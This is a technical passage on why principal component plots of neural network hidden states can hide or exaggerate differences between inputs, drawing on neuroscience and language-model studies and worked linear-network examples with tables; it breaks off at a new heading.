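The data in a trajectory plot cover every time step, so the total variance includes changes over time that all inputs share, as well as noise and the differences between classes. If the network's activity rises at the start of every trial and falls at the end, the first component can mostly reflect that rise and fall rather than the class difference. Averaging over trials doesn't fix this, because it removes the noise but not the shared changes.

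In brain recordings, Kaufman, Seely and colleagues (2016) found that the largest component of motor cortex activity reflected when a movement took place, not which movement it was (*The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*). *Movement-specific signaling is differentially distributed across motor cortex* reports that when mice pushed or pulled with a forelimb, most neurons in one deep layer of motor cortex responded the same way to both movements, and a minority responded differently. A plot of only the largest component of such activity would show similar paths for different movements, even though the animal tells them apart.

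### What the plot does guarantee

If inputs separate in the plot by more than noise would produce, they also separate in the full hidden state, by the data-processing inequality. PCA is arguably the best general-purpose two-dimensional view, because no other projection onto two dimensions preserves more of the total squared distance between pairs of hidden states.

The variance share also limits how far apart two inputs can be in the dimensions that the plot leaves out. Let T be the total variance and f the share that the plotted components hold, so that the omitted components hold (1 − f)T. For two equally common inputs whose means lie a distance D apart in the omitted dimensions, the class difference contributes D²/4 to that remaining variance, and it can't contribute more than all of it. Therefore

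D ≤ √( 4(1 − f)T )

In the two-axis example with only axis 1 plotted, (1 − f)T is 0.26, so the limit is 1.02, and the actual distance is 1. A plot that shows 95% of the variance can leave out a difference of up to 0.45√T, where √T is the overall spread of the data.

This limits the distance but not d-prime, which also depends on the noise. The distance reaches its limit only if the omitted dimensions contain no noise, and d-prime is then infinite.

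The limit is also looser for rare inputs and brief differences. If one of two inputs occurs on 1% of trials, the factor 4 becomes 1/(0.01 × 0.99), or about 101, and the means can be about five times as far apart. If the data pool 50 time steps and the inputs differ at only one of them, the omitted difference at that step can be about seven times the limit for a constant difference. A plot that shows a high share of the variance can therefore omit a large but brief difference between two trajectories.

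### An easy feature and a hard one

This would matter little in practice if trained networks gave the most variance to whatever they compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether they do by training networks to output two independent facts about the same input.

The input was a list of 32 binary values. The easy feature was the value of one of them. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four others were on, which extends the exclusive-or problem from two inputs to four. The remaining values were irrelevant. A four-layer feedforward network learned to output both features perfectly on inputs it had not seen in training.

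The network reads out both answers linearly from its last hidden layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%. If each feature is present half the time, a tenfold difference in variance puts the easy feature's class means about three times as far apart as the hard feature's, but both gaps were wide enough for perfect accuracy.

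In a plot of the first two components, the states formed two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. The researchers also kept only the leading components and passed the result to the output layer. With two components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the leading components instead, the hard feature was preserved better than the easy one. In networks with more easy features to learn, the hard feature moved to even later components, much as clause embedding in Elman's network involved component 11.

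A further experiment showed that the network used these small differences. The researchers calculated the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then shifted the network's states by adding or subtracting multiples of it. Shifts along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature but didn't change its answers about the easy one unless they were extremely large. Reversing answers about the hard feature took smaller shifts than reversing answers about the easy one, so low variance may make a feature easier to disrupt even though it doesn't make the network's answers about it less accurate.

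Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two main causes. The first is the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more variance. Training a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it.

The second cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute exclusive-or by detecting "either but not both", or by detecting "first without second" and "second without first" separately. These methods produce different patterns of activity, and a measure of only the final answer misses some of them. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted every pattern of activity related to the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first.

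Features present in only 10% of the training data also accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. The researchers suggest that networks learn rare features later because fewer training updates involve them. But part of the difference could come from how variance is calculated. If the distance between class means is fixed, the variance a feature contributes is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs that have the feature. This is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, so the rare feature would contribute only 36% as much variance.

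The bias toward easy features isn't universal. In one task, image networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to its output, represented an object's shape with more variance than its colour, although they learned colour faster. Some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a slight bias toward hard features. A researcher therefore can't correct a plot by assuming that the difficult computation always lies in the later components.

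Lampinen and colleagues doubt that methods like PCA give a complete account of what a network computes, but they don't conclude that studying hidden states is futile. PCA did find the easy feature, which the network used. They also warn against ignoring variance altogether, because many low-variance components are just noise. In their two-feature network, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer affected the output.

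### The same behaviour with different hidden states

Mathematical work on simpler networks explains how a network's behaviour can leave its variance so free. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the input weights W₁ produce the hidden state and the output weights W₂ read it, so the output is W₂W₁x. Multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix A, and W₂ by its inverse:

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The output is unchanged for every input, but each hidden state h is now Ah. Any direction in the hidden space can therefore be rescaled without affecting behaviour, as single units can be in some nonlinear networks.

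In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the best solutions for networks of this kind. Some families allow almost arbitrary hidden states. Others, which keep the hidden activity or the weights as small as possible, fix how similar the hidden states for different inputs are to one another.

They also found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network toward the constrained families, because it leaves the network much less freedom in how to represent the task. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input were not enough. They proved this for linear networks and used simulations to extend the findings to nonlinear ones. If the result holds more widely, the component plot of a network that tolerates noise in its weights should be a better guide to its task than the plot of a network that only performs well.

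### Readouts that avoid the leading components

In recurrent networks, the size of the output weights affects whether the leading components are related to the output. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues trained networks to produce a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a pulse at the start of the trial. They gave one network small output weights and another large ones, and both learned the task.

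In the network with small output weights, the first two components reconstructed the output almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 (R² is the proportion of the output's variance that the reconstruction captures). In the other network, the first two components gave an R² of only 0.005, and it took eight to get above 0.9. This difference would have been hard to predict from the variance shares, since 90% of the variance lay in four components in the first network and five in the second.

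Schuessler and colleagues call the first kind of activity "aligned" and the second "oblique". They explain the difference by writing the output as a product of three numbers:

output = (size of the output weights) × (size of the hidden state) × (correlation between the two)

The task fixes the output, and the hidden state can't become very small because the network needs strong internal activity to stay stable under noise. If the output weights are large, their correlation with the hidden state has to be small, so the largest principal components are nearly at right angles to the directions the readout uses. The same pattern appeared in networks trained on five different tasks.

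Large output weights also amplify noise along the output directions. The oblique networks learned to reduce this noise with negative feedback, which made it weaker along those directions than along randomly chosen ones. After training, they therefore resembled the two-axis example, with large activity in directions that matter little to the output and small, reliable activity in the directions that matter most.

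For the rotating signal, the first two components of the oblique network were misleading in another way. The trajectories for clockwise and anticlockwise trials turned in the same direction in the plot, while the outputs turned in opposite directions. The two trajectories may still have been separate, because paths that turn the same way can lie in different places. A reader who can't reconstruct the output from the plot may therefore still be able to tell the inputs apart.

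According to Schuessler and colleagues, common software starts networks with large output weights by default, so researchers who keep the defaults should expect oblique activity. Recordings from monkeys fell between the extremes. When the animals turned a hand pedal, the number of components needed to reconstruct hand velocity was 70 to 80% of the number needed to cover 90% of the neural variance. When they controlled a cursor through a brain-computer interface, that proportion was only 3 to 6% in the two largest data sets. The experimenters had usually chosen the interface's output weights to lie within the leading components, which probably explains much of the difference.

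### Thousands of small dimensions in visual cortex

The experiments on trained networks involve a handful of features, but a brain looking at natural scenes has far more to represent. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, measured how many dimensions the brain uses by analysing scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs, most more than once.

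Ordinary PCA would have mixed responses to the photographs with noise. The researchers instead looked for directions along which two viewings of the same photographs produced matching responses, then measured the match on held-out photographs. The match averages zero for a dimension that contains only noise. They found reliable, stimulus-related variance across almost four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and it declined as a power law with no cutoff. After they aligned the responses of different people, they found many of the same dimensions in every person.

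In one participant, the variance along each dimension was roughly proportional to the dimension's rank raised to the power −1.6. If this rule held exactly over 10,000 dimensions, the first two would account for about 58% of the stimulus-related variance and the first ten for about 82%. The remaining 18% would be spread thinly over the other 9,990 dimensions. Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that reducing the data to any small number of dimensions loses a meaningful amount of information about the stimulus.

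They detected the smallest dimensions only by averaging over many at a time, so the result doesn't identify what any single one represents. Reliable variance also doesn't prove that the brain uses it. A frontal region outside the visual system showed a similar decline, although its signal was about ten times weaker. The study does show that low variance is not the same as noise, contrary to the assumption behind discarding the later components.

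### Outlier activations in language models

The most extreme cases occur in language models. Most of these are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate hidden state for each token at each layer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a few coordinates in these states with values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. These massive activations occur mostly at a single position in the text and barely change between inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the hidden state at that token keeps nearly the same direction through the layers after the activation appears, whatever the input.

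When a PCA includes a token with massive activations alongside ordinary tokens, the variance between them is very large. The first component then mostly separates that token from the others and contains little information about which text the model is processing. Removing the massive activations can still hurt the model's performance, so a direction can be important to the network even if it is nearly useless for telling inputs apart.

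Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in ten language models and found that the first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. They were studying sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a model's hidden states from a small number of learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component.

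Those two figures are compatible because the first component accounts for most of the total variance. If it holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost exactly, the error in the other components looks smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − w). For Qwen-2.5-7B, that factor was about 890. Similarly, in a component plot, a variance share of 99.9% may reflect little more than one unusual token.

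Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes solves the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% because the massive activations aren't confined to the first position.

Some measurements show less dominance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components were enough to reach 50 to 90% of the variance in models with very large activations in their middle layers, while other models, including Llama-3-8B, required hundreds. The Llama-3-8B result seems to conflict with the 97% that Delisle and Tan report for a closely related model, but a difference in how the two analyses treated the first token could explain this. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found only moderate concentration, with the largest single coordinate holding about 9% of the variance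 on average and the top five about 19%. A principal component can combine several coordinates, so these figures don't directly contradict the others. They do show that the severity of the problem depends on the model and on which tokens the researcher includes.

### Shapes that PCA creates

PCA can also produce misleading patterns. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's demonstration that smooth signals can have wave-like principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Trajectory plots of hidden states are prone to this because hidden states often change smoothly from one time step to the next.

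Small differences in timing are enough to cause it. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case in which every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i runs slightly early or late by an amount τᵢ. If aᵢ is the strength of its response, its activity is approximately

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The first term is the original signal. The second follows its rate of change, which is positive as the signal rises and negative as it falls. PCA can turn these into two components, and plotting one against the other gives a loop. A reader might mistake the loop for a rotation in the network's dynamics when the signal only rose and fell once, at slightly different times across the network.

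A similar illusion can arise across the layers of a network with residual connections. Each layer adds an update to the state it receives, so even random updates accumulate into a random walk. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, warns that such a walk can look patterned in a plot of its leading principal components.

False oscillations can be recognised by their usual pattern, in which each component has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more of the variance (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, *From Neurons to Neutrons*, 2024). The networks in that paper, which predicted properties of atomic nuclei, arranged the numbers of protons and neutrons along a spiral in the leading components. The spiral's finer structure, such as a split between even and odd numbers, didn't match that pattern. The team also kept only the leading components and passed the reduced states through the rest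 of the network. The network kept most of its accuracy with relatively few components, so the leading ones contained much of what it used.

Two states that appear apart in a principal component plot must differ in the full network, even if the plot shows false oscillations, because no projection can separate identical states. But false oscillations make comparisons of shape less reliable. Activity for two inputs may trace the same arc only because it changes smoothly in both cases, and the two can still differ in components that the plot leaves out.

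## How altered connections can make trajectories overlap in the plot

A change to a network's weights can bring two trajectories together in a component plot in three ways. It can amplify activity that varies in the same way whichever input is present, until the plotted axes mostly capture that activity. It can rotate the difference between the responses to the two inputs out of the plotted plane. Or it can shrink that difference. Amplification and rotation can leave d-prime unchanged. Shrinking usually lowers it, because noise that enters later doesn't shrink too.

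### Gains in a linear network

All three effects appear in a linear network small enough to work out by hand:

τ dx/dt = −x + Wx + u

Here x is the hidden state, u is the input to each unit, W holds the recurrent weights and τ sets the speed. The term −x is a leak that pulls each unit's activity back towards zero. If the input stays constant, the activity settles where the right-hand side is zero, which means that (I − W)x = u, or

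x = (I − W)⁻¹u

Suppose W is symmetric. It then has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ the matrix I − W multiplies activity by 1 − λ. Its inverse divides by the same number, so the network responds to input along that direction with a gain of

g = 1 / (1 − λ)

An eigenvalue of 0 passes the input through unchanged, 0.9 amplifies it ten times, and −1 halves it. At 1 or above, the activity never settles. The gain is very sensitive to small changes in an eigenvalue just below 1. Multiplying every weight by 1.05 turns an eigenvalue of 0.95 into 0.9975, which raises the gain from 20 to 400.

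Most networks of interest are nonlinear, but the linear case is still a useful guide to them. Clark (2026), in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, showed that the covariance matrix of a large nonlinear network with random weights matches that of a linear network with the same weights and independent noise as its input. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so the two networks also have the same principal components. *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in chaotic networks with an effective connection strength close to 1, the large component variances follow a power law with exponent −5/3, as they do in linear networks. Both results are for random weights and may not hold after training.

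### The intact network

Suppose the network has ten units and receives two equally common inputs, which differ by 2 along a direction w. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction enters with the input and passes through the recurrence. More noise of the same size enters after the recurrence, as it would if the units' outputs were slightly imprecise. Both noise values stay constant within a trial.

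A direction with gain g then has a noise variance of 0.25g² + 0.25, and if g is the gain along w, the inputs end up 2g apart. So

d′ = 2g / √(0.25g² + 0.25) = 4g / √(g² + 1)

In the intact network, W is zero and every gain is 1. The noise variance is 0.5 in every direction, so d-prime is 2 / 0.71 = 2.83, which gives 92% accuracy. The class difference adds 2²/4 = 1 to the variance along w, bringing it to 1.5. The other nine directions have a variance of 0.5 each, so the total variance is 6. The participation ratio is 36 / (2.25 + 9 × 0.25) = 8.0.

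The first principal component lies along w, so a plot shows the two inputs as separate clouds. Nine directions tie for the second-largest variance, so sampling error determines the second component.

### Case A: amplifying what the inputs share

If W now has an eigenvalue of 0.95 along a direction a and 0.9 along a direction b, both at right angles to w and to each other, the gains along a and b are 20 and 10. The inputs don't differ along a or b, so the network amplifies only noise there. The variance becomes 0.25 × 400 + 0.25 = 100.25 along a and 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 = 25.25 along b.

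Along w, the inputs are still 2 apart, the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.71, and d-prime is still 2.83. But w now accounts for only 1.5 of the total variance of 130.5, and the participation ratio has fallen from 8.0 to 1.59. The first two components are a and b, which hold 125.5 / 130.5 = 96% of the variance, so the two inputs form a single oval cloud in the plot.

A third component would include w. With a third amplified direction, it wouldn't.

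The network's own output may still become less accurate. Suppose the readout has unit length, lies almost along w, and has a weight of 0.1 on direction a. In the intact network, this small misalignment leaves accuracy at 92%. In case A, it adds a noise variance of 0.01 × 100.25, or about 1, to the 0.5 from the other directions. The readout's d-prime falls to 1.63 and its accuracy to 79%, although a new linear decoder would still reach 92%. A drop in performance together with a collapsed plot therefore does not prove that the hidden state has lost the difference.

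The overlap can also depend on which part of the trial the researcher plots. Activity that starts at zero reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−(1 − λ)t/τ) of its final value by time t. It reaches 63% of its final value after 20τ along a, but after only τ along w. At time τ in case A, w still has the most variance, so components fitted to activity at that time would show the inputs apart. By 3τ, both amplified directions have more variance than w.

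### Case B: shrinking the difference

Case B keeps the eigenvalues along a and b and adds an eigenvalue of −19 along w. The gain along w is 1/20, so the inputs end up 0.1 apart. The first noise shrinks too, but the second doesn't, so the noise variance along w is 0.25 × 0.0025 + 0.25 = 0.2506. D-prime is 0.1 / 0.5006 = 0.20, and the best linear decoder is right on 54% of trials.

| | Intact | Case A | Case B |
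|---|---|---|---|
| Gain along w | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Distance between inputs | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Variance along w | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.253 |
| Variance along a | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100.25 |
| Variance along b | 0.5 | 25.25 | 25.25 |
| Other seven directions together | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total variance | 6.0 | 130.5 | 129.3 |
| Share of first two components | 33% | 96% | 97% |
| Participation ratio | 8.0 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
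| d-prime | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy of best linear decoder | 92% | 92% | 54% |

The two-component plots for cases A and B look the same. Both show an oval cloud with standard deviations of about 10 and 5, in which the two inputs lie on top of each other. The participation ratios differ by 0.03, which is too small to detect in a realistic sample.

Shrinking the difference without amplifying anything else would raise the participation ratio. With an eigenvalue of −19 along w and zeros elsewhere, nine directions have a variance of 0.5 and one has 0.253, so the ratio rises from 8.0 to 9.8 while d-prime falls to 0.20. Neither a rise nor a fall in dimension is therefore a reliable sign of a change in separability.

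### Where the noise enters

Case B loses information only because of the second noise. Without it, the inputs would be 2g apart with a noise standard deviation of 0.5g, so d-prime would be 4 at any gain. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons*, make the same point about linear Fisher information, which corresponds to squared d-prime for very small differences between inputs. In their model of spiking neurons, the strength of the recurrent connections did not affect this information in an infinitely large network. In finite networks, stronger excitatory connections reduced it by spreading each neuron's random spiking to the others.

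A formula for noise on both sides of a linear map comes from Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2017), in *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*. In the notation used here, with G for the map and δ for the difference between the inputs before it, the formula is

d′² = δᵀ [ Σ_before + (Gᵀ Σ_after⁻¹ G)⁻¹ ]⁻¹ δ

They derived the formula for one layer feeding another, but it also applies to a linear recurrent network at steady state, which is a single map, G = (I − W)⁻¹. The second term in the brackets is the later noise in units of the input. In case B, a later noise variance of 0.25 after a gain of 0.05 is equivalent to a variance of 0.25 / 0.0025 = 100 at the input, so squared d-prime is 4 / (0.25 + 100) = 0.04. In case A, the two terms in the brackets are 0.25 and 0.25 along w, so squared d-prime is 4 / 0.5 = 8.

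Zylberberg and colleagues also compared two model populations of 100 neurons that carried equal information and had nearly the same amount of variability, but differed in how their noise was correlated. The same noise, added at a later stage, destroyed far more of the information from one population than from the other. A perturbation could therefore leave d-prime unchanged at one stage and still make the difference easier for noise to obscure at the next.

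The timing of the noise also matters. *Learning shapes cortical dynamics to enhance integration of relevant sensory input* derives the information in a recurrent network's output at one instant, and finds that it depends on the network's dynamics and the statistics of its input. If the input noise in the ten-unit example fluctuated rapidly within a trial, a high-gain direction would average the fluctuations over a longer time than a low-gain one, because it responds more slowly. Squared d-prime along w would then be proportional to 1 / (1 − λ), even with no later noise, so an eigenvalue of −19 would cut d-prime by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. A decoder that combined many time steps could recover some of that loss, since earlier states still hold evidence that the current state has lost.

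An eigenvalue of −19 also requires a continuous-time network. A linear network that updates in discrete steps, h(t) = Wh(t−1) + u, has the same steady-state formula, but it is unstable if any eigenvalue lies outside the range from −1 to 1. With symmetric weights, the lowest possible gain in such a network is therefore one half, which would lower d-prime only to 1.79 and accuracy only to 81%.

Such a network can lose much more of the difference between trajectories after the input ends, because the difference is then multiplied by λ at every step. With an eigenvalue of 0.95 along w, 36% of the difference is left after 20 steps. If a perturbation weakens all the weights by 10%, the eigenvalue becomes 0.855 and only 4% is left. The trajectories in a memory task can overlap for this reason alone, and if there is noise at every step, they actually become less separable.

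### Rotating the difference out of the plane

A symmetric W with w among its eigenvectors can only stretch or shrink the difference. To turn it, the weights have to carry activity from one direction into another. Take a direction v at right angles to w, and let W act on the plane of the two as

W = [ 0.83  −0.98 ; 0.98  0.83 ]

where 0.83 is 1 − cos 80° and 0.98 is sin 80°. The inverse of I − W is then a pure rotation by 80 degrees. The network is stable, because the real part of both eigenvalues is 0.83. It turns the difference from w most of the way towards v and keeps its length at 2. The noise was equally strong in every direction and still is, so d-prime remains 2.83.

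A researcher who keeps the old first component as an axis now sees a difference of only 2 × cos 80° = 0.35. On that axis alone, d-prime is 0.49, and the best threshold gets 60% of trials right. The old second component could show part of the rest if it overlaps with v. If it is perpendicular to v, the clouds in the plot almost coincide.

The angle doesn't determine how much separation the plot loses. A one-way connection that reads activity along w and writes it along v with a strength of 5.67 also turns the difference by 80 degrees, but it adds 11.3 along v and leaves the original 2 along w. The old axis therefore still shows the full separation, and d-prime in the whole space rises to 3.89.

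Circuits of excitatory and inhibitory units produce turns like this routinely. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, analyse the smallest version, with one unit of each type and weights

W = s [ 1  −r ; 1  −r ]

where s is the overall strength and r is the strength of inhibition relative to excitation. With s = 4 and r = 1.25, an input of (1, −1), which pushes the two units in opposite directions, produces a steady state of (5.5, 3.5), in which both are active. The response is 4.6 times as long as the input and points 77 degrees away from it. An input of (1, 1) merely shrinks to (0.5, 0.5). According to *Active filtering*, a review of recurrent circuits in sensory cortex, this kind of amplification can be fast, with responses that begin and end promptly. Amplification by an eigenvalue near 1 is slow.

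Lowering r to 0.8 changes the eigenvalue from −1 to 0.8 and the response to (1, 1) from (0.5, 0.5) to (5, 5). So moderately weakening inhibition can make the units' shared activity ten times as large. Shifting the balance of excitation and inhibition, as Teng and colleagues did, should produce amplification and rotation together.

Some networks are built to keep their activity in a chosen plane. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 64 units to follow a noisy two-dimensional oscillator. Because activity at right angles to the plane doesn't show in the projection, they restricted the weights, inputs and noise to forms that can't push activity out of the plane, and the leak removes any activity that starts outside it. Adding ordinary weight noise would break that restriction,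 so the projection could miss some of the activity.

### Fixed, refitted and pooled axes

The choice of axes determines which of these effects the plot can show. Axes fitted to the intact network and kept fixed show whether the altered network still uses the old directions. Axes refitted to the altered network show the directions in which it varies most. Pooled axes, fitted to equal numbers of states from both networks, are a compromise. If the intact network's second component is perpendicular to v in the ten-unit example, they show the following distances between the two inputs in the altered network, compared with the original distance of 2.

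| Altered network | d-prime | Fixed axes | Refitted axes | Pooled axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation by 80° | 2.83 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Cases A and B can be distinguished on fixed axes because the intact network's first component happens to lie along w. Fixed axes don't show the separation after the rotation, though refitted axes show it perfectly. A network that combined case A with the rotation would look collapsed on both sets of axes, even though its d-prime would still be 2.83.

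Pooling works for the rotation because the old and new differences each add variance, and the first two pooled components span the plane that contains both. In case A, pooling makes the plot worse because the amplified network adds so much variance along a and b that these become the first two pooled components, and the two inputs then overlap in the plot of the intact network as well. Anyone looking only at the pooled plot would conclude that the inputs were not separated before the perturbation and that the perturbation did not change this.

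Refitted plots also can't be compared point by point, because PCA may flip a component's sign or swap the order of two components with similar variance. A trajectory can then appear to have moved when only the axes have changed.

*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, which models the circuit that prepares arm movements, uses fixed axes but also tracks activity outside them. The researchers averaged the unperturbed activity over the last 400 milliseconds of preparation for each of eight movements and kept the components that captured 90% of the variance. Then they stimulated random inhibitory units for 400 milliseconds and tracked the recovery in that subspace, in a second subspace fitted to each perturbation experiment, and in the remaining dimensions. Although they perturbed activity rather than weights, the same measurements would have detected the rotation in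 the ten-unit example.

Something like a rotation also happens in brains without any deliberate perturbation. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that the spatial tuning of single neurons changed over time in every cortical region the researchers recorded. For each session, they correlated the population's activity at every pair of 36 positions. The pattern of correlations barely changed between sessions (the average correlation between sessions' patterns was 0.957, against 0.210 when the position labels were shuffled). The population therefore preserved the relations between positions while the tuning of individual neurons changed. A plot that keeps the first session's axes could in principle show such a code fading, although these correlations don't measure noise and so don't give d-prime for any pair of positions.

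### Centring, unit scaling and axis limits

Preprocessing can also hide a difference or exaggerate it. If the researcher skips centring, the first component mostly points from the origin to the average state. Suppose each of the ten units in the intact network had an average activity of 5, and the average state was perpendicular to w. The squared length of the average state would be 250, and the first component would account for 98% of the squared activity without separating the trajectories. The difference along w would appear only on the second axis.

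Pooling data from the two networks can also make the difference between them one of the plotted axes. If the perturbation moves every state by 10 in some direction, the gap between the networks contributes a variance of 10²/4 = 25, which is more than enough to make that direction an axis. Centring each network separately removes the gap, but also hides that the perturbation moved the activity. Some researchers also subtract the average across inputs at each time step. This removes any rise and fall that all inputs share, so the components of the averaged trajectories describe only differences between inputs. It does not remove the trial-to-trial noise that dominates the plot in case A.

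Dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation undoes the amplification in case A only if a and b are each the activity of a single unit. In that case, if w spreads evenly over the other eight units, those units stay correlated after scaling, and w becomes the first component again. If w is also the activity of a single unit, all ten units have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so no direction stands out and chance determines the PCA axes. If a instead spreads evenly over all ten units, every unit has roughly the same large variance, so scaling changes almost nothing.

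Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this problem in large networks whose units differed in gain (how strongly each unit's output responded). The unequal gains still affected the dimension of the activity after the units were normalised, because they had already shaped the dynamics through the recurrent connections. Units with large gains still contributed more to the leading patterns. Multiplying the normalised activity by random factors with the same distribution as the gains reduced the dimension less than the real gains did.

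The scaling factor should also be the same for all the conditions being compared. *Rapid Online Corrections for Proprioceptive and Visual Perturbations Recruit Similar Circuits*, a study of motor cortex, divided each neuron's activity by its range plus five spikes per second. The researchers computed the range over all perturbation types together, so each neuron had one constant, although they then ran PCA on each type separately. A separate constant for each type would have hidden any change in the size of a neuron's response from one type to another.

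Plotting software also scales the axes. *Ten quick tips for effective dimensionality reduction* recommends giving one unit the same length on every axis of a PCA plot, and warns that common programs produce square plots by default. Equal unit lengths keep distances in proportion, but they can hide a small, reliable difference, as in the earlier two-axis example.

Axis limits matter when comparing two plots. If a perturbation shrinks every state of a noiseless network to a twentieth of its size, the trajectories collapse to a dot when both plots have the same limits, even though no information is lost. With automatic limits, the two plots look identical. Automatic limits can also hide a real loss of information. In case B, averaging over enough trials would leave only the difference of 0.1 between the inputs, and the software would enlarge it to fill the frame, just as the difference of 2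 did before.

### Connection strength and dimension

Cases A and B use eigenvalues chosen for illustration. Theoretical studies have examined how random or partly random weights affect the dimension of activity, which is usually measured by the participation ratio.

For networks that respond to noise without becoming unstable, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, give a simple relation:

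participation ratio / number of units = (1 − R²)²

R is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the effective connectivity, which accounts for how responsive each unit currently is. The network becomes unstable at R = 1. Raising R from 0.30 to 0.35 lowers the dimension by only 7%, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the dimension nearly fourfold, from 3.6% of the number of units to less than 1%. A small change in the weights can therefore greatly change a component plot if the network was already close to instability.

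The researchers estimated R from recordings of mouse visual cortex, which they divided into periods of steady activity. R was above 0.8 in 93% of these periods and above 0.9 in 17%. The dimension often changed by half or more between periods in the same session. The synapses presumably changed little, but the dimension also depends on how strongly neurons respond to their inputs, which varies with their level of activity. If a perturbation alters the overall level of activity, a comparison between the intact and altered networks may also reflect this kind of change.

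Networks with stronger connections can generate chaotic activity without input, and in that state further strengthening has the opposite effect on dimension. *Dimension of activity in random neural networks* (2022) reports that dimension increases with connection strength in the chaotic state but stays well below the number of units, however strong the connections become. Clark and colleagues note that just above the onset of chaos, dimension grows with the cube of the distance from the onset. Dimension is therefore lowest near the onset and rises on either side. Strengthening all the weights could concentrate activity in a few components if the network is below the onset, but spread it across more components if the network is above it.

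Clark and colleagues then asked what difference the structure of the connections makes. They built weight matrices as sums of random modes with chosen strengths. Despite the nonlinearity, just two numbers determined the dimension of the activity: the typical strength of a connection, and the effective rank, which is a participation ratio for the squared mode strengths divided by the number of units. Fewer dominant modes always meant a lower dimension. Near the onset of chaos, the dimension is that of an unstructured network multiplied by

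1 / (1 + 1/effective rank)

If the number of modes is a quarter of the number of units, and those modes share all the strength equally, the effective rank is 0.25 and the dimension is a fifth of its unstructured value.

The effective rank did not affect the statistics of single units. If two networks had equal connection strengths but different effective ranks, their units would fluctuate by the same amount and at the same speed, and would differ only in how they vary together. An altered network whose units each look normal may therefore still produce a very different component plot. Real wiring can be quite concentrated in a subset of modes. In the fruit fly's central brain, which has about 18,000 neurons, the researchers found a participation ratio for the squared mode strengths of 0.18 per neuron, compared with 0.5 for random wiring.

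*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) studies networks whose weights combine one structured mode with random connections. A strong structured mode organises the activity along a single direction. Random connections spread the activity over all the other directions and, when strong enough, make it chaotic. Adding weight noise to such a network could lower the share of variance that a two-component plot captures, while strengthening the structured mode could raise it.

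None of these formulas includes the difference between two inputs. In case A and case B, the amplified directions set the dimension, while separability depended on what happened along w. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues explain why amplification affects dimension so much more than suppression does. In their linear networks with noisy input, an eigenvalue approaching 1 made the variance along one direction grow without limit, which brought the dimension close to 1. A strongly negative eigenvalue could at most remove the variance along one direction, so the dimension stayed high.

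### Low-rank suppression

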